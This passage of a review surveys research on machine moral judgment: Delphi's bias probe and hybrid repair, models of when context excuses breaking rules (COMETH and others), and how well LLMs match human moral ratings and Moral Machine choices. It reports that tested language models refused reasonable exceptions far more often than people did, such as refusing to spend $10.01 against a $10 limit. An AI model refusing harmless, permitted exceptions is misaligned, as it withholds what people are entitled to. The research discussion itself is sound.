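
Jiang and colleagues built such a set from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They wrote 38 sentence templates about rights and filled each one with the names of 213 groups, producing 8,094 sentences such as "poor people have the right to own property". They assumed that everybody has every right in the declaration and counted any answer that disagreed as bias.

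Delphi failed on 1.3% of the sentences. The error counts in the table are calculated from the published rates. The table's last column is for Delphi+, a later version discussed below.

| Category | Groups | Delphi's errors | Delphi+'s errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic status | 13 | 30 (6.1%) | 10 (2.0%) |
| Continent of origin | 8 | 9 (3.0%) | 7 (2.3%) |
| Country of origin | 67 | 46 (1.8%) | 28 (1.1%) |
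| Nine other categories | 125 | 20 (0.4%) | 10 (0.2%) |
| Total | 213 | 105 (1.3%) | 55 (0.7%) |

The error rate was highest for poor, homeless and lower-class people, though Delphi also denied some rights to the wealthy. Errors about people from particular countries, including North Korea and Iran, were more numerous in total. Delphi made no errors about gender or sexual orientation. The probe tests only whether Delphi affirms rights in formal sentences, so this result is consistent with the offensive comparisons that users found.

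Some of the 105 errors may not reflect prejudice. "Poor people have the right to own property" could be read as a claim about what the law or the world currently allows. Other sentences describe abuses, such as people from a given country being arbitrarily arrested, and the probe counts agreement as an error even where the description is accurate. To check this, Jiang and colleagues changed the sentences to say that people *should* have each right. The error rate fell from 1.3% to 0.2%, or from 105 errors to about 15. Most of the errors therefore depended on reading the sentences as claims about how things are. The remaining errors, including some about homeless people and North Koreans, are better evidence of bias that Delphi learned from its data.

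### Does a model that outputs verdicts describe or prescribe?

Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as a descriptive model, which reports what people think without claiming that they are right. Talat and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, deny that this is possible. They argue that even if the Norm Bank represented everyone's judgments fairly, it would be useful only for describing morality. An answer such as "it's wrong" is a moral judgment, a claim about how people ought to act, so a model that produces such answers "cannot avoid creating and reinforcing norms", whatever its makers intend.

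They support this point with an argument about disagreement. Jiang and colleagues had praised the diversity of the judgments in their data. Diversity is a virtue in a description of what people think, because people disagree, but a guide to conduct that contains every conflicting judgment contradicts itself. On this view, pooling judgments can produce a record of opinion but not an ethics, and Delphi's makers had confused the two.

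In the later version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues answer that one can report common moral beliefs without endorsing or spreading them. Their example is the World Values Survey, which has asked thousands of people about their moral views since 1981 and publishes the dominant answers by country. Readers do not take these results as instructions. Claiming that people ought to follow the majority would require a further argument, which Jiang and colleagues say they do not make. They also reject the argument about contradictions, because moral philosophers normally begin with conflicting intuitions and work toward consistent principles, much as scientists begin with conflicting measurements. Disagreement in the starting material is therefore no obstacle in principle, though Jiang and colleagues accept that Delphi does not itself resolve conflicts as those philosophers require.

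The second reply is sound within its limits, but its comparison with a survey is weaker. A survey gives the percentage of a named population that disapproves of something. Delphi gave only a verdict, with no population or percentage, so a user couldn't tell a near-consensus from a narrow majority. Replacing "says" with "speculates" made the verdict more tentative without identifying whose opinion it was. A line such as "most American crowdworkers would probably call this rude" would have been a description. A model could also give the probability of each answer, as choice models of the Moral Machine do. Jiang and colleagues list something similar as future work.

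They also used Delphi as a standard in their own experiments. In one, a second language model wrote stories sentence by sentence, and a program used Delphi's scores to choose the most morally acceptable continuation. Human raters found that the characters in these stories behaved better and came to better ends, and that the writing was no worse. This is a sensible use, but it treats Delphi's scores as a standard to follow rather than a survey of people's judgments. Talat and colleagues close by warning against this kind of work, in which they include the Moral Machine. They argue that researchers should not assume a future in which technology depends on automated moral judgments and leaves people out of the decision.

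### Delphi+: more examples on chosen topics

The researchers tried two ways to reduce Delphi's errors. For the simpler one, Delphi+, they selected 78,131 entries that users had typed into the website. About 13,000 concerned gender, 16,000 race and 30,000 other identities such as religion or nationality. The rest were common questions on other topics. Crowdworkers saw each entry with Delphi's answer and corrected any answer they thought was wrong. This produced about 200,000 new examples, including differing answers where workers disagreed. The researchers then trained the model on these examples and the Norm Bank.

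Errors on the rights probe fell from 1.3% to 0.7%, while accuracy on the Norm Bank changed by at most 0.3 points. Errors about socioeconomic groups fell the most, from 30 to 10. Errors about disability stayed at four and errors about religion rose from one to two, but these counts are too small to mean much.

Jiang and colleagues call this a step toward guiding the model from the top down. The researchers only chose the questions, and crowdworkers still supplied the answers. This is a mild structured prior, because the researchers decided that mistakes about identity mattered and gave the model more data on it. Delphi also remains a model of what people think, which it would not have been if the researchers had instructed it always to affirm everybody's rights.

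Two features of the method limit what the improvement shows. The workers started from Delphi's answers, and people often correct a given answer too little, as may also have happened with the Moral Machine's sliders. The probe also covers the same kind of topic as the new training data, so it doesn't show whether Delphi+ is better at, say, deciding when a benefit excuses a harm. Retraining removed about 50 of the 105 errors, whereas adding the word "should" to the sentences had removed about 90 without retraining.

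### The hybrid: rules, a graph and a vote

The more ambitious repair adds explicit reasoning around Delphi. The idea is that a person asked about genocide that creates jobs would consider the killing and the jobs separately and see that the killing matters far more. Jiang and colleagues built a program that imitates this in four steps.

It first uses a parser to split the description at words such as "to", "because" or "if", so that "shooting a bear to save your child" becomes "shooting a bear" and "save your child". GPT-3 writes paraphrases of the whole description, such as "defending your child by shooting a bear", and filters remove those that change the meaning.

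Next, the program collects verdicts from Delphi on the original sentence, each paraphrase and each part. It gets others by applying a set of rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, who tried to set out the "common morality" that thoughtful people use without stating it. Gert's ten rules forbid killing, causing pain, disabling, depriving people of freedom or pleasure, deceiving and cheating, and they require people to keep promises, obey the law and do their duty. Jiang and colleagues say they chose Gert's theory to demonstrate the method, without endorsing it, and that the method could also use other rules.

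A computer can't apply "do not kill" directly to a sentence, so the program uses COMET, a language model trained on 1.33 million pieces of common-sense knowledge, to infer what the person in the event wanted, what they needed beforehand and how others will see them. It counts the morally significant words in these inferences and applies rules to the counts. For example, if an event is more strongly associated with protecting life than with killing, the verdict is probably neutral.

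The program then builds a graph in which each verdict is a node labeled positive, neutral or negative. An edge joins two verdicts that can't both be right, for example when Delphi gives different answers to a sentence and its paraphrase, or when one verdict implies the opposite of another.

Finally, it looks for the most consistent set of verdicts. This is a MAX-SAT problem, short for maximum satisfiability, in which a program searches for the true-or-false values that satisfy as many conditions as possible. Here the program maximizes:

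Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ xᵢⱼ, where xᵢⱼ ≤ 2 − xᵢ − xⱼ

xᵢ is 1 if the program keeps verdict i and 0 if it drops it, and wᵢ is the verdict's weight. Delphi's verdicts on the original sentence and its paraphrases have a weight of 3, and its verdicts on the parts and all the rules' verdicts have a weight of 1. The second sum has one term for each edge, which is 1 unless the program keeps both of the conflicting verdicts. The program thus earns points for every verdict it keeps and one point for every conflict it avoids. A majority vote among the surviving verdicts gives the final answer.

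### Working through "mass genocide for greater good"

Delphi labeled this phrase neutral. The published graph for it contains eleven verdicts:

| Source | What it covers | Verdict | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Mass genocide for greater good (original) | Neutral | 3 |
| Delphi | Mass genocide in order to achieve a greater good | Negative | 3 |
| Delphi | Mass genocide in the name of the greater good | Negative | 3 |
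| Delphi | Mass genocide | Negative | 1 |
| Delphi | Achieve a greater good | Positive | 1 |
| Rules | Do not kill (two versions) | Negative | 1 each |
| Rules | Moral impartiality (two versions) | Negative | 1 each |
| Rules | Moral valency (two versions) | Negative | 1 each |

A rule can appear twice because the program applies it both to the whole event and to its parts. "Moral valency" is the balance of good and bad words in COMET's inferences.

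Suppose the neutral verdict on the original phrase conflicts with all nine negative ones. If the program keeps it along with the nine, it earns the verdict's weight of 3. If it drops the verdict, it loses those 3 points but earns 9 for avoiding nine conflicts, so it drops Delphi's original answer. More generally, a verdict with a weight of 3 is worth dropping if it conflicts with at least four that the program keeps, and a verdict with a weight of 1 if it conflicts with at least two. If "achieve a greater good" conflicts with two or more of the negative verdicts, the program drops it too. Nine negative verdicts remain, so the final answer is negative.

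The example doesn't show that the hybrid needs all its parts. Nine of the eleven verdicts were negative from the start, so a majority vote would have given the same answer without any optimization. A majority vote among Delphi's own five verdicts would also have given that answer without the rules, since three of them were negative. Delphi was wrong about one wording but right about two others that mean the same thing, so asking the same question in several ways would have been enough to correct the mistake.

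### A gain on hard cases and a loss on ordinary ones

Jiang and colleagues tested the hybrid on strongly morally charged entries from the website that were difficult for Delphi. Five annotators judged each entry, and the majority's answer counted as correct. The hybrid was 3.7 points more accurate than Delphi on these entries and 2.0 points less accurate on a sample from the Norm Bank. Jiang and colleagues consider the loss small for a system that is easier to interpret.

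On accuracy alone, the hybrid is better only if more than about 35% of the questions are of the difficult kind, since 0.35 × 3.7 is about equal to 0.65 × 2.0. That is a high share for everyday use. But accuracy counts all errors equally, and approving of genocide is much worse than misjudging when to mow the lawn. Someone who wanted a safeguard against the worst answers could reasonably accept lower overall accuracy.

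The gain may also come partly from how the researchers chose the test. On a set of cases that are difficult for one system, another system that makes different mistakes will tend to do better, even if it is no better in general. A new set of charged questions, chosen without regard to Delphi's answers, would give a fairer comparison. The published comparison is between Delphi and the complete hybrid, so it doesn't show how much the paraphrases, the rules and the optimization each contributed to the 3.7-point gain.

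One would expect a rigid prior to cause the loss on ordinary cases. Rules based on word counts might, for instance, treat "killing time" as a kind of killing. The Norm Bank, which Delphi learned from, contains the evidence to correct such a mistake, but more data can't change a hand-written rule.

### How far down the explanation goes

The graph does make part of the decision visible. In the genocide example, it shows that Delphi's answer to the original phrase differed from the others, which verdicts outweighed it, and which rules contributed. A user who disagrees with a rule can remove it and run the program again. Users can't inspect or change a decision this way with Delphi by itself, because it computes its answer from 11 billion numbers in a single step.

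But the graph shows only how the program combined the verdicts. Delphi's five verdicts, which carry 11 of the 17 points of weight in the example, remain opaque. A reader can see that "mass genocide" was negative, but not what in Delphi's training made it negative, or why the words "for greater good" changed the answer when "in the name of the greater good" did not.

The rules are also less transparent than their names suggest. A node marked "do not kill", which resembles Gert's principle, records that COMET, another neural network, produced words on a list that the researchers associated with killing. If COMET misidentifies what a person intended, the rule will give a wrong verdict for a reason that doesn't appear in the graph.

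The hybrid is interpretable at a different step than the models from SRM. Agrawal and colleagues' final choice model takes plain facts as inputs, such as how many children are crossing and whether they have the signal, but the 211 overlapping weights that combine them are hard to interpret. The hybrid combines its inputs with a short formula that has weights of 3 and 1, so the hard part to interpret is how it gets those inputs. Before any rule can apply to a description in ordinary language, the act has to be classified, for example as a killing or as protecting a child, and in the hybrid neural networks do this.

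## Learning when context excuses breaking a moral rule

The rules in the Delphi hybrid, such as "do not kill", have exceptions that most people accept. For example, someone may shoot an attacker to save a child or steal food for a starving family. A hand-built theory can list some exceptions in advance, but people also judge cases that nobody thought to list. Several groups have tried to predict these judgments with models that a person can read. Psychologists chose the considerations that can excuse a breach in most of these models, but a language model chooses them in COMETH, the most recent one.

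### Exceptions to a rule about waiting in line

In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) studied the rule against cutting in line. They analyzed 301 people's judgments of 25 scenarios set at a deli, a bathroom or an airport. Approval varied by degree across the scenarios, and no simple rule, such as "you may cut if you don't want what the line is for", fit the pattern.

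The participants also rated how cutting in line would affect each person involved, and how things would go if everyone in that situation did it. Answers to the last question, which tests what psychologists call universalization, correlated most strongly with people's verdicts. But people who disapprove of an act may also rate its effects more harshly, so the correlation does not show that the ratings produced the verdicts.

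The researchers then built a model with three layers: the facts of the scenario, the ratings, and the verdict. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2025), in a summary with the same title, report that its best version predicted 78.7% of held-out verdicts. XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting, did equally well, and a random forest reached 76.5%, so the psychological structure did not reduce accuracy. But people have to supply the ratings, which is why later researchers turned to language models.

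### Asking a language model the psychologists' questions

*When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) presents 148 short cases about three rules: no cutting in line, no damaging a neighbor's property, and an invented summer-camp rule against cannonballing into the pool. Dozens of people judged each case. For instance, 88% would let a diabetic who urgently needs sugar order first, but only 5% would let someone whose flight leaves in three hours skip the line.

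MoralCoT is a form of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. It draws on contractualism, the view that an act is acceptable if the people it affects could agree to it. The program prompts a language model to say what the rule is for, whether this breach would defeat that purpose, and who would gain or lose. It adds each answer to the prompt, then prompts the model to say whether breaking the rule is OK.

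With InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, the questions raised accuracy only from 64.4% to 66.1%. Always answering "no" would have scored 60.8%, and Delphi scored 61.3%. F1, a measure on which always choosing the more common answer scores poorly, rose more, from 53.9 to 64.5 out of 100.

The theory may not be the reason for this improvement. InstructGPT correctly identified whether an act fit the rule's purpose only 40% of the time, compared with 37% for guessing. But it clearly became less rigid. Without the questions, nearly all its errors were refusals to allow an exception that most people accepted, and that share fell to two-thirds with them.

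### Moving the final judgment into a formula

In MoralCoT, the language model still makes the final judgment. Kwon, Tenenbaum and Levine (2024), in *Neuro-Symbolic Models of Human Moral Judgment*, instead used GPT-4 to describe each case and a separate formula to judge it. One formula covers cases in which a stranger offers a man named Hank money to damage his neighbor's property:

P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(offer − β × cost of repair)))

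Here β sets how heavily the damage counts against the payment, and γ sets how sharply opinion shifts. GPT-4 only has to estimate the cost of repairing the damage. With β at 2 and γ at 0.002, the formula predicts that 83% of people will approve if the offer is $1,000 and the repair would cost $100. If the repair would cost $800, the figure falls to 23%.

Kwon and colleagues tested three kinds of model on Jin and colleagues' cases. In the first, GPT-4 also named the features, and a linear regression learned how to combine them. In the second, psychologists supplied the features and the regression combined them. In the third, psychologists supplied the features and, where one existed, the formula for combining them. The last column of the table is the average difference between the predicted and actual share of people who approved.

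| Method | Accuracy | F1 | Average error in the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 84.3% | 83.2 | 29 points |
| GPT-4 with MoralCoT | 72.1% | 67.0 | 37 points |
| GPT-4 names and rates features, regression combines them | 83.3% | 83.6 | 10 points |
| GPT-4 rates psychologists' features, regression combines them | 84.1% | 84.3 | 10 points |
| GPT-4 rates psychologists' features, their formula combines them | 84.1% | 84.3 | 11 points |
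| People rate psychologists' features, their formula combines them | 88.1% | 88.3 | 8 points |

MoralCoT's questions had helped a weaker model, but they made GPT-4 considerably worse. The formulas barely changed how often GPT-4 matched the majority, but they greatly improved its estimates of how divided people were. Part of that improvement comes from fitting the regressions to human answers, which GPT-4 alone did not have.

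The best predictions used people's own ratings, even though GPT-4's estimates were often more accurate. People tended to overestimate repair costs, and their moral judgments followed those estimates. Kwon and colleagues found something similar in a story about a fishing hook that is harmless unless too many people use it. GPT-4 correctly estimated that harm would begin at a threshold number of users, while people expected harm to increase as the number approached that threshold. A model that predicts human judgments should therefore use the facts as people perceive them, even when they are mistaken.

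### How COMETH learns contexts

Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025) introduced COMETH in *Morality is Contextual*. It groups cases by how people judged them, and a language model then describes what the cases in each group have in common. COMETH uses no formula from psychology.

The researchers started with MoralChoice, a published set of ambiguous dilemmas, and picked those in which one option broke exactly one of three rules: don't kill, don't deceive, and don't break the law. They used GPT-4 to reduce these dilemmas to six general actions: euthanasia, killing to protect, lying to support someone, lying for self-interest, stealing, and illegal protest. They then wrote 50 scenarios for each action with GPT-4's help, or 300 in total. (A passage in the appendix gives 60, apparently left over from an earlier version.) In every scenario, the participant only judges what someone else has already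 done.

The 101 participants, most of them French or Spanish, each answered "blame", "neutral" or "support" for one set of 50 scenarios. Each scenario therefore has about 17 judgments.

In one scenario, a farmer shoots a stranger who is walking toward his barn late at night. The published shares match 3 people blaming him, 4 neutral and 10 supporting him. COMETH first sorts the scenario by action, here killing to protect. It then compares the judgments with those of each "moral context", a group of scenarios about the same action that people judged similarly. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if two distributions are identical:

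D = Σ p · ln(p / q)

Here p is the share of people who gave each verdict on the scenario, and q is the corresponding share in the context. In the closest context, 8% of judgments are blame, 33% neutral and 59% support. The three terms are about 0.137, −0.081 and 0.001, so their sum, D, is about 0.06. The program adds a scenario to the closest context if D is below 0.12 and otherwise starts a new one. It merges two contexts if they become nearly identical. This produced four to six contexts for each action.

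A new scenario has no human judgments, so COMETH must place it by its description. The language model receives all the contexts for an action and names five features that distinguish each one, such as "armed attacker" or "late at night". It must avoid moral terms such as "justified". It then marks each feature as present or absent in every scenario. A small model learns how much weight each feature deserves and scores how well a scenario fits each context. Finally, a softmax function, which extends the logistic rule to more than two options, turns the scores into probabilities:

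P(context k) = e^(score k) / Σ e^(score j)

The farmer's scores are 1.020, 0.437, −0.273, 0.740 and −1.685. These give the first context a probability of 38% and the fourth 28%, so the model selects the first. It then predicts the most common verdict in that context, support, which was also the majority's verdict.

The published trace shows the reasons for this choice, and one of them is false. The language model marked "armed attacker" as present, but the scenario includes no weapon or attack.

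### Seventeen judgments per scenario

Morlat and colleagues chose the thresholds of 0.12 and 0.03 using artificial scenarios with 1,000 judgments each, where chance hardly affects the shares. With 17 judgments, one person's change of mind moves a share by six points. Even if a scenario fit a context perfectly, chance alone would push D above 0.12 about one time in eight. Some of the contexts, or some of their members, may therefore result from small samples.

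The researchers varied both thresholds and report that the contexts remained stable. They tested stability by presenting the scenarios in different orders and comparing the resulting contexts. But reordering leaves every judgment unchanged, so this test cannot show how much the contexts depend on which 17 people answered. Repeating the grouping with random subsets of the participants would be more informative.

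The grouping method also has little effect on accuracy. When Morlat and colleagues assign each scenario to a context using human judgments of that scenario, the most common verdict in the context matches the majority verdict on the scenario about 90% of the time. K-means, a standard clustering method, does equally well with only two to four contexts per action. Morlat and colleagues prefer their finer contexts because K-means can group a scenario that 40% of people condemn with one that 80% condemn.

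### How well COMETH predicts

Morlat and colleagues report that COMETH matched the majority's verdict in about 60% of scenarios, twice the 30% that the same three language models achieved when simply asked for a verdict. The 30% appears to count every reply in the wrong format as an error. This heavily penalizes the Llama model, which on one prompt gave no usable reply about euthanasia. Qwen, the largest of the three, always used the right format, so it provides a fairer comparison. The table averages Qwen's results over the prompts. The last column comes from a separate test that used features the researchers had assigned by hand when they wrote the scenarios.

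| Action | Qwen alone | COMETH with Qwen | COMETH with hand-made features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing to protect | 54% | 91% | 44% |
| Stealing | 34% | 79% | 74% |
| Euthanasia | 15% | 67% | 90% |
| Illegal protest | 62% | 54% | 94% |
| Lying to support someone | 59% | 35% | 32% |
| Lying for self-interest | 44% | 31% | 20% |
| Average | 45% | 59% | 59% |

COMETH's average is 14 points higher than Qwen's, but Qwen alone was better on three of the six actions. For both kinds of lie, COMETH did about as well as picking one of the three verdicts at random. Since contexts that use the human judgments are about 90% accurate, most of the lost accuracy must come from placing scenarios by their features. The hand-made features support this diagnosis, since they raised accuracy on protests by 40 points and lowered it on protective killings by 47.

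Qwen on its own also had no access to the participants' answers, while COMETH learned from 48 of the 50 scenarios about an action before predicting the other two. A better baseline would always predict the most common verdict for each action. If most people support nearly all the protective killings, this baseline would do well without using context.

Morlat and colleagues also compared their weighted model with standard methods on a separate set of 50 theft scenarios, using features from GPT-4. Their model placed 82% of the scenarios in the right context, against 40% for a random forest, 46% for logistic regression and 54% for a support vector machine. This test measures how well the methods recover COMETH's own contexts, not how well they predict human verdicts. The lead over logistic regression is surprisingly large, since both methods weight the same yes-or-no features, and needs to be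 confirmed on more than 50 scenarios.

### Are these the features people use?

In another published example, a father steals food for his starving children. The language model marked eight of 25 features as present. "Food for family" and "urgent need" fit the description, but the model also marked "fruit from stall", "snacks from cafeteria" and "winter essentials", which are not in the description. Morlat and colleagues consider the markings consistent with a human's. If the markings are this unreliable, though, a weight on "fruit from stall" is little evidence of how people judge the theft of fruit.

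Several of the names, such as "bicycle for transport", also seem to describe a single scenario rather than a kind of excuse. The language model apparently received all the scenarios, including those later held out for testing, before it named the features. A feature taken from a held-out scenario can reveal which context that scenario belongs to, so COMETH might do worse on entirely new scenarios.

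Changing one circumstance at a time shows more directly what people respond to. Sauter and Schirmer (2026) did this in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, using dilemmas from MoralChoice, which COMETH also drew on. Among 132 people who judged 20 dilemmas, support for breaking the rule rose by 12 points when the person affected was a relative or friend, 10 points when the text described suffering vividly, and 8 points when it spelled out the benefits. Most of the 22 language models they tested responded most strongly to the benefits. The human ranking is tentative because it rests on only 20 dilemmas, but it suggests that a language model asked to name what matters might underrate personal ties.

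People also respond to how serious a breach is, which yes-or-no features cannot easily represent. DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, asked 303 people about everyday policies. About 60% approved a delivery 0.01 miles outside the permitted area, but only 9% approved one 15 miles outside it. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Resource-rational moral judgment*, found that people in two dilemmas were more likely to reason beyond the general rule when more was at stake. A feature such as "urgent need" may therefore carry much more weight in a serious case than in a trivial one.

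Models can also learn from the reasons people give. The language models that DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues tested, most of them from 2024 and 2025, refused to make exceptions far more often than people did. Telling the models to reason as consequentialists or virtue ethicists did not help. When a friend had set a limit of $10 for flour, GPT-4o refused to pay $10.01 under either instruction, whereas 92% of people would have bought it. Fine-tuning OpenAI models on just 50 human explanations brought their decisions closer to people's, including in scenarios unrelated to the training examples. COMETH learns separate features and weights for each action, so what it learns about theft cannot help it with lies. But the fine-tuned models have no comparable list of features and weights to inspect, and the explanations they write may not describe how they reached their decisions.

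## General language models as predictors of average moral ratings

Researchers can also ask a general language model for moral ratings without first training it on moral judgments. Dillion, Tandon and colleagues (2023) started the debate about this method with *Can AI language models replace human participants?* They took 464 short scenarios from five published studies, such as yelling at a server or saving someone from being hit by a car, and compared people's average ratings with those of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. The correlation was 0.95. GPT-3.5 also outperformed Delphi, a model trained to predict moral judgments.

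The test gave GPT-3.5 only 16 rated scenarios as examples before it rated the other 464, so its predictions were close to zero-shot, meaning made with no examples in the prompt. Axios' *Social scientists look to AI models to study human behavior* (2023) reports that Kurt Gray, a psychologist on the team, had assumed experiments were off limits for AI but now wondered whether some of them still needed people. The paper describes the finding more cautiously, as "just one anecdote".

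### Correlation and agreement

Suppose that people's average ratings of three acts are −3, 0 and 3, and a model's ratings are −1, 0 and 1. With h for the human ratings, m for the model's, and a bar for an average, the correlation is:

r = Σ(h − h̄)(m − m̄) / √(Σ(h − h̄)² × Σ(m − m̄)²) = 6 / √(18 × 2) = 1

The correlation is perfect, although the model is wrong by two points on two of the three acts. It would also be perfect if the model had answered 2, 3 and 4, which would rate the worst act as good. Correlation measures how well the model's answers would fit the ratings after being shifted and stretched in the best possible way, while agreement measures how well they fit unchanged.

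Matthew Grizzard and colleagues tested GPT-4o and the GPT-3.5 model that Dillion and colleagues had used on 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations that 940 people had rated. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that the models' ratings correlated highly with people's but clearly differed from them in 52 of the 60 situations. The models rated good and neutral acts as better than people did and bad acts as worse, which is the opposite of the errors in the example above.

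The models also gave many situations the same score. One used nine different scores for the 60 situations and the other used 16, while people's average ratings took 57 different values. An average over many people will take more values than a single answer, so these counts overstate the difference. But a model that gives the same score to two situations that people rate very differently is still wrong about at least one of them.

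### Thirty scenarios with a few words changed

In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) rewrote 30 of the 464 scenarios, keeping the words similar but changing the meaning. They recruited 400 people in the United States and kept the 374 who passed an attention check. Each person rated either the originals or the new versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). Four language models rated both. The instructions warned both people and models that some behaviors would seem bizarre and that the surprising words were not errors.

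| Change | People's average | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to free *wrongfully* → *rightfully* convicted prisoners | 2.6 → −1.4 | 3.9 → 3.8 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to *shame* → *shave* him | −2.9 → 0.5 | −3.9 → −3.8 |
| Closing the elevator door on an elderly *neighbor* → *mosquito* | −2.4 → 1.2 | −3.5 → −3.3 |
| Setting traps to kill *stray cats* → *rats* | −2.8 → 1.2 | −4.0 → −1.6 |
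| Driving *an hour* → *a second* out of one's way for a friend | 3.1 → 3.0 | 3.8 → 3.8 |

All four models matched people almost perfectly on the originals and much less well on the new versions:

| Model | Correlation with people, original | Correlation with people, reworded | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
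| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |
| People | – | – | 2.20 |

Centaur, Binz and colleagues' fine-tuned version of Llama, did no better here than Llama itself. The differences among the four models are uncertain because 30 scenarios are too few to reliably distinguish a correlation of 0.46 from one of 0.64.

The published ratings also show that the original test was easy. People rated all 30 acts clearly good or clearly bad, with no average rating between −1.9 and 2.4, so a program that answered 1 for every good act and −1 for every bad one would also have had a correlation of 0.99 with people's ratings. GPT-4o-mini's rating was more extreme than people's for 29 of the 30 acts, and the typical gap was 0.9 points.

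The new versions are a harder test because people's averages for most of them are closer to zero. Sorting these acts perfectly into good and bad would give a correlation of only about 0.85, so part of the fall comes from the choice of scenarios. But the models did considerably worse than 0.85. People's averages changed sign for eight acts, while GPT-4o-mini's never did. Its typical gap from people tripled to 2.8 points.

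Some people may also have missed the changed word, since they gave helping a man in a wheelchair *into* a busy intersection an average rating of 1.8. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini are also several generations behind current models, which may well take the mosquito into account. Schröder and colleagues conclude that language models in general do not simulate human psychology, but their experiment supports the narrower claim that a near-perfect correlation on familiar scenarios did not carry over to slightly different ones.

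### Possible causes

One possible cause is memorization, since the original scenarios came from published papers and a model's training text may have included them or discussions of them. Dillion and colleagues checked for this and concluded that GPT-3.5 had not merely memorized the scenarios.

Schröder and colleagues instead argue that a model trained on text should be expected to generalize to prompts with similar words, even if their meanings differ. On this view, "shave him" gets the rating for "shame him" because the rest of the sentence is the same. Their experiment can't separate the two explanations, because a model that remembered the original and a model that relied on word overlap would both give the new version the old rating. It would help to test models on paraphrases that change most of the words but keep the meaning, and on scenarios with no published original. A model that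 relied on memory or word overlap should do worse on the paraphrases than people do, and one that relied on memory alone should do worse on all new scenarios, whether or not they resemble old ones.

A third problem, which rewording does not test, is that models' ratings show too little spread. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* describes a dilemma in which handing one employee over to smugglers would save the rest. About 30% of human participants gave this the lowest of seven ratings, and 33% gave it one of the top three. ChatGPT rated it 2 and Claude Sonnet 3. Either number might be a fair guess at the average, but neither shows that people were divided. Dillion and colleagues accept this limit and write that any given model can act as only a single participant.

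Newer models may not be better at this. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* reports a large study in which training a raw language model to be a helpful assistant made it worse at imitating people, and the loss grew with each generation of models. A company that trains a chatbot to give careful, considerate answers has no reason to keep it answering like an average person.

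### Language models on Moral Machine dilemmas

The Moral Machine allows a more detailed comparison because it shows which preferences a model shares with people. Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, described the game's dilemmas in words to four models, and bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2025), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, extended the study to 52. Most of the models judged between 10,000 and 50,000 random dilemmas. The researchers then calculated the same nine effects that Awad and colleagues had measured in people, such as the preference for the young, and combined the differences into a distance:

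d = √Σ(aᵢ − hᵢ)²

Here aᵢ is one of the model's effects and hᵢ is the corresponding human effect. This measures agreement, unlike correlation, so a model scores worse for exaggerating a preference as well as for reversing it.

| Model | Distance from people |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (January 2024 version) | 0.6 |
| Llama 3 and 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 0.9–1.0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet and Opus | 1.2 |
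| Gemma 2, 2 and 9 billion parameters | about 2.0 |

bin Ahmad and Takemoto describe the larger models as relatively close to people. A baseline they do not give makes this less impressive. A program that chose at random would have nine effects of zero, and its distance from people, calculated from the human effects, would be about 1.1. The median for models with public weights was 1.2, which is no better than random choice. For models that companies keep private, the median was 0.9.

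However, a model can differ this much from people for different reasons. GPT-4 had effects above 0.9 for saving humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, compared with about 0.6 for people. This means GPT-4 saved the humans more than 95% of the time, while people did so about 80% of the time. Takemoto calls such decisions uncompromising. But a program that always picked the more popular side would look just as uncompromising, and it would predict individual choices as accurately as any program could from the dilemma alone. Its choices would resemble those of one very consistent player, whereas the human effects combine the choices of many people who disagree.

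Some models also had preferences opposite to people's. Claude 3 Sonnet and Opus favored passengers over pedestrians and people of low status over people of high status. Even GPT-4 slightly preferred large people to fit ones. Adjusting for overconfidence would not correct these errors about what people prefer.

Among models with public weights, larger ones tended to be closer to people, with a rank correlation of −0.54 between size and distance. Updates did not consistently reduce the distance. It was 0.8 for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and 1.6 for its successor, Llama 3.1. Researchers therefore have to check each new version of a model, even if they have checked the previous one.

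*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024) compared 19 models with the Moral Machine's players in more than 100 languages. Most of the models did not match people's preferences strongly, but they did about as well in languages with little online text as in widely written ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, stresses that the models' judgments match people's well in some languages and poorly in others. Both can be right if the match varies between languages for reasons other than the amount of training text.

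### Burying the relevant facts

Every scenario so far, such as "Person X cheated to win", contains little besides the morally relevant facts. In everyday life, people have to pick these facts out for themselves. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can do so in *Discerning What Matters*.

The first experiment by Kilov and colleagues used 12 scenarios from earlier research. Six models and a group of ordinary people named the relevant features, weighted them, gave reasons, reached a verdict and listed what other information would be useful. Then 590 other people compared pairs of answers and chose the better one on each of these five points. The Bradley–Terry model, which uses the same logistic rule as the choice models described earlier, turned these comparisons into scores.

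No model did significantly worse than the human group on any of the five points, and several did better. GPT-4o had the largest lead in picking out relevant features, at 0.33, which means judges would prefer its answer to the human one about 58% of the time. This is a modest advantage, but the human answers were better than typical ones because the researchers had selected the best of four to six responses to each scenario.

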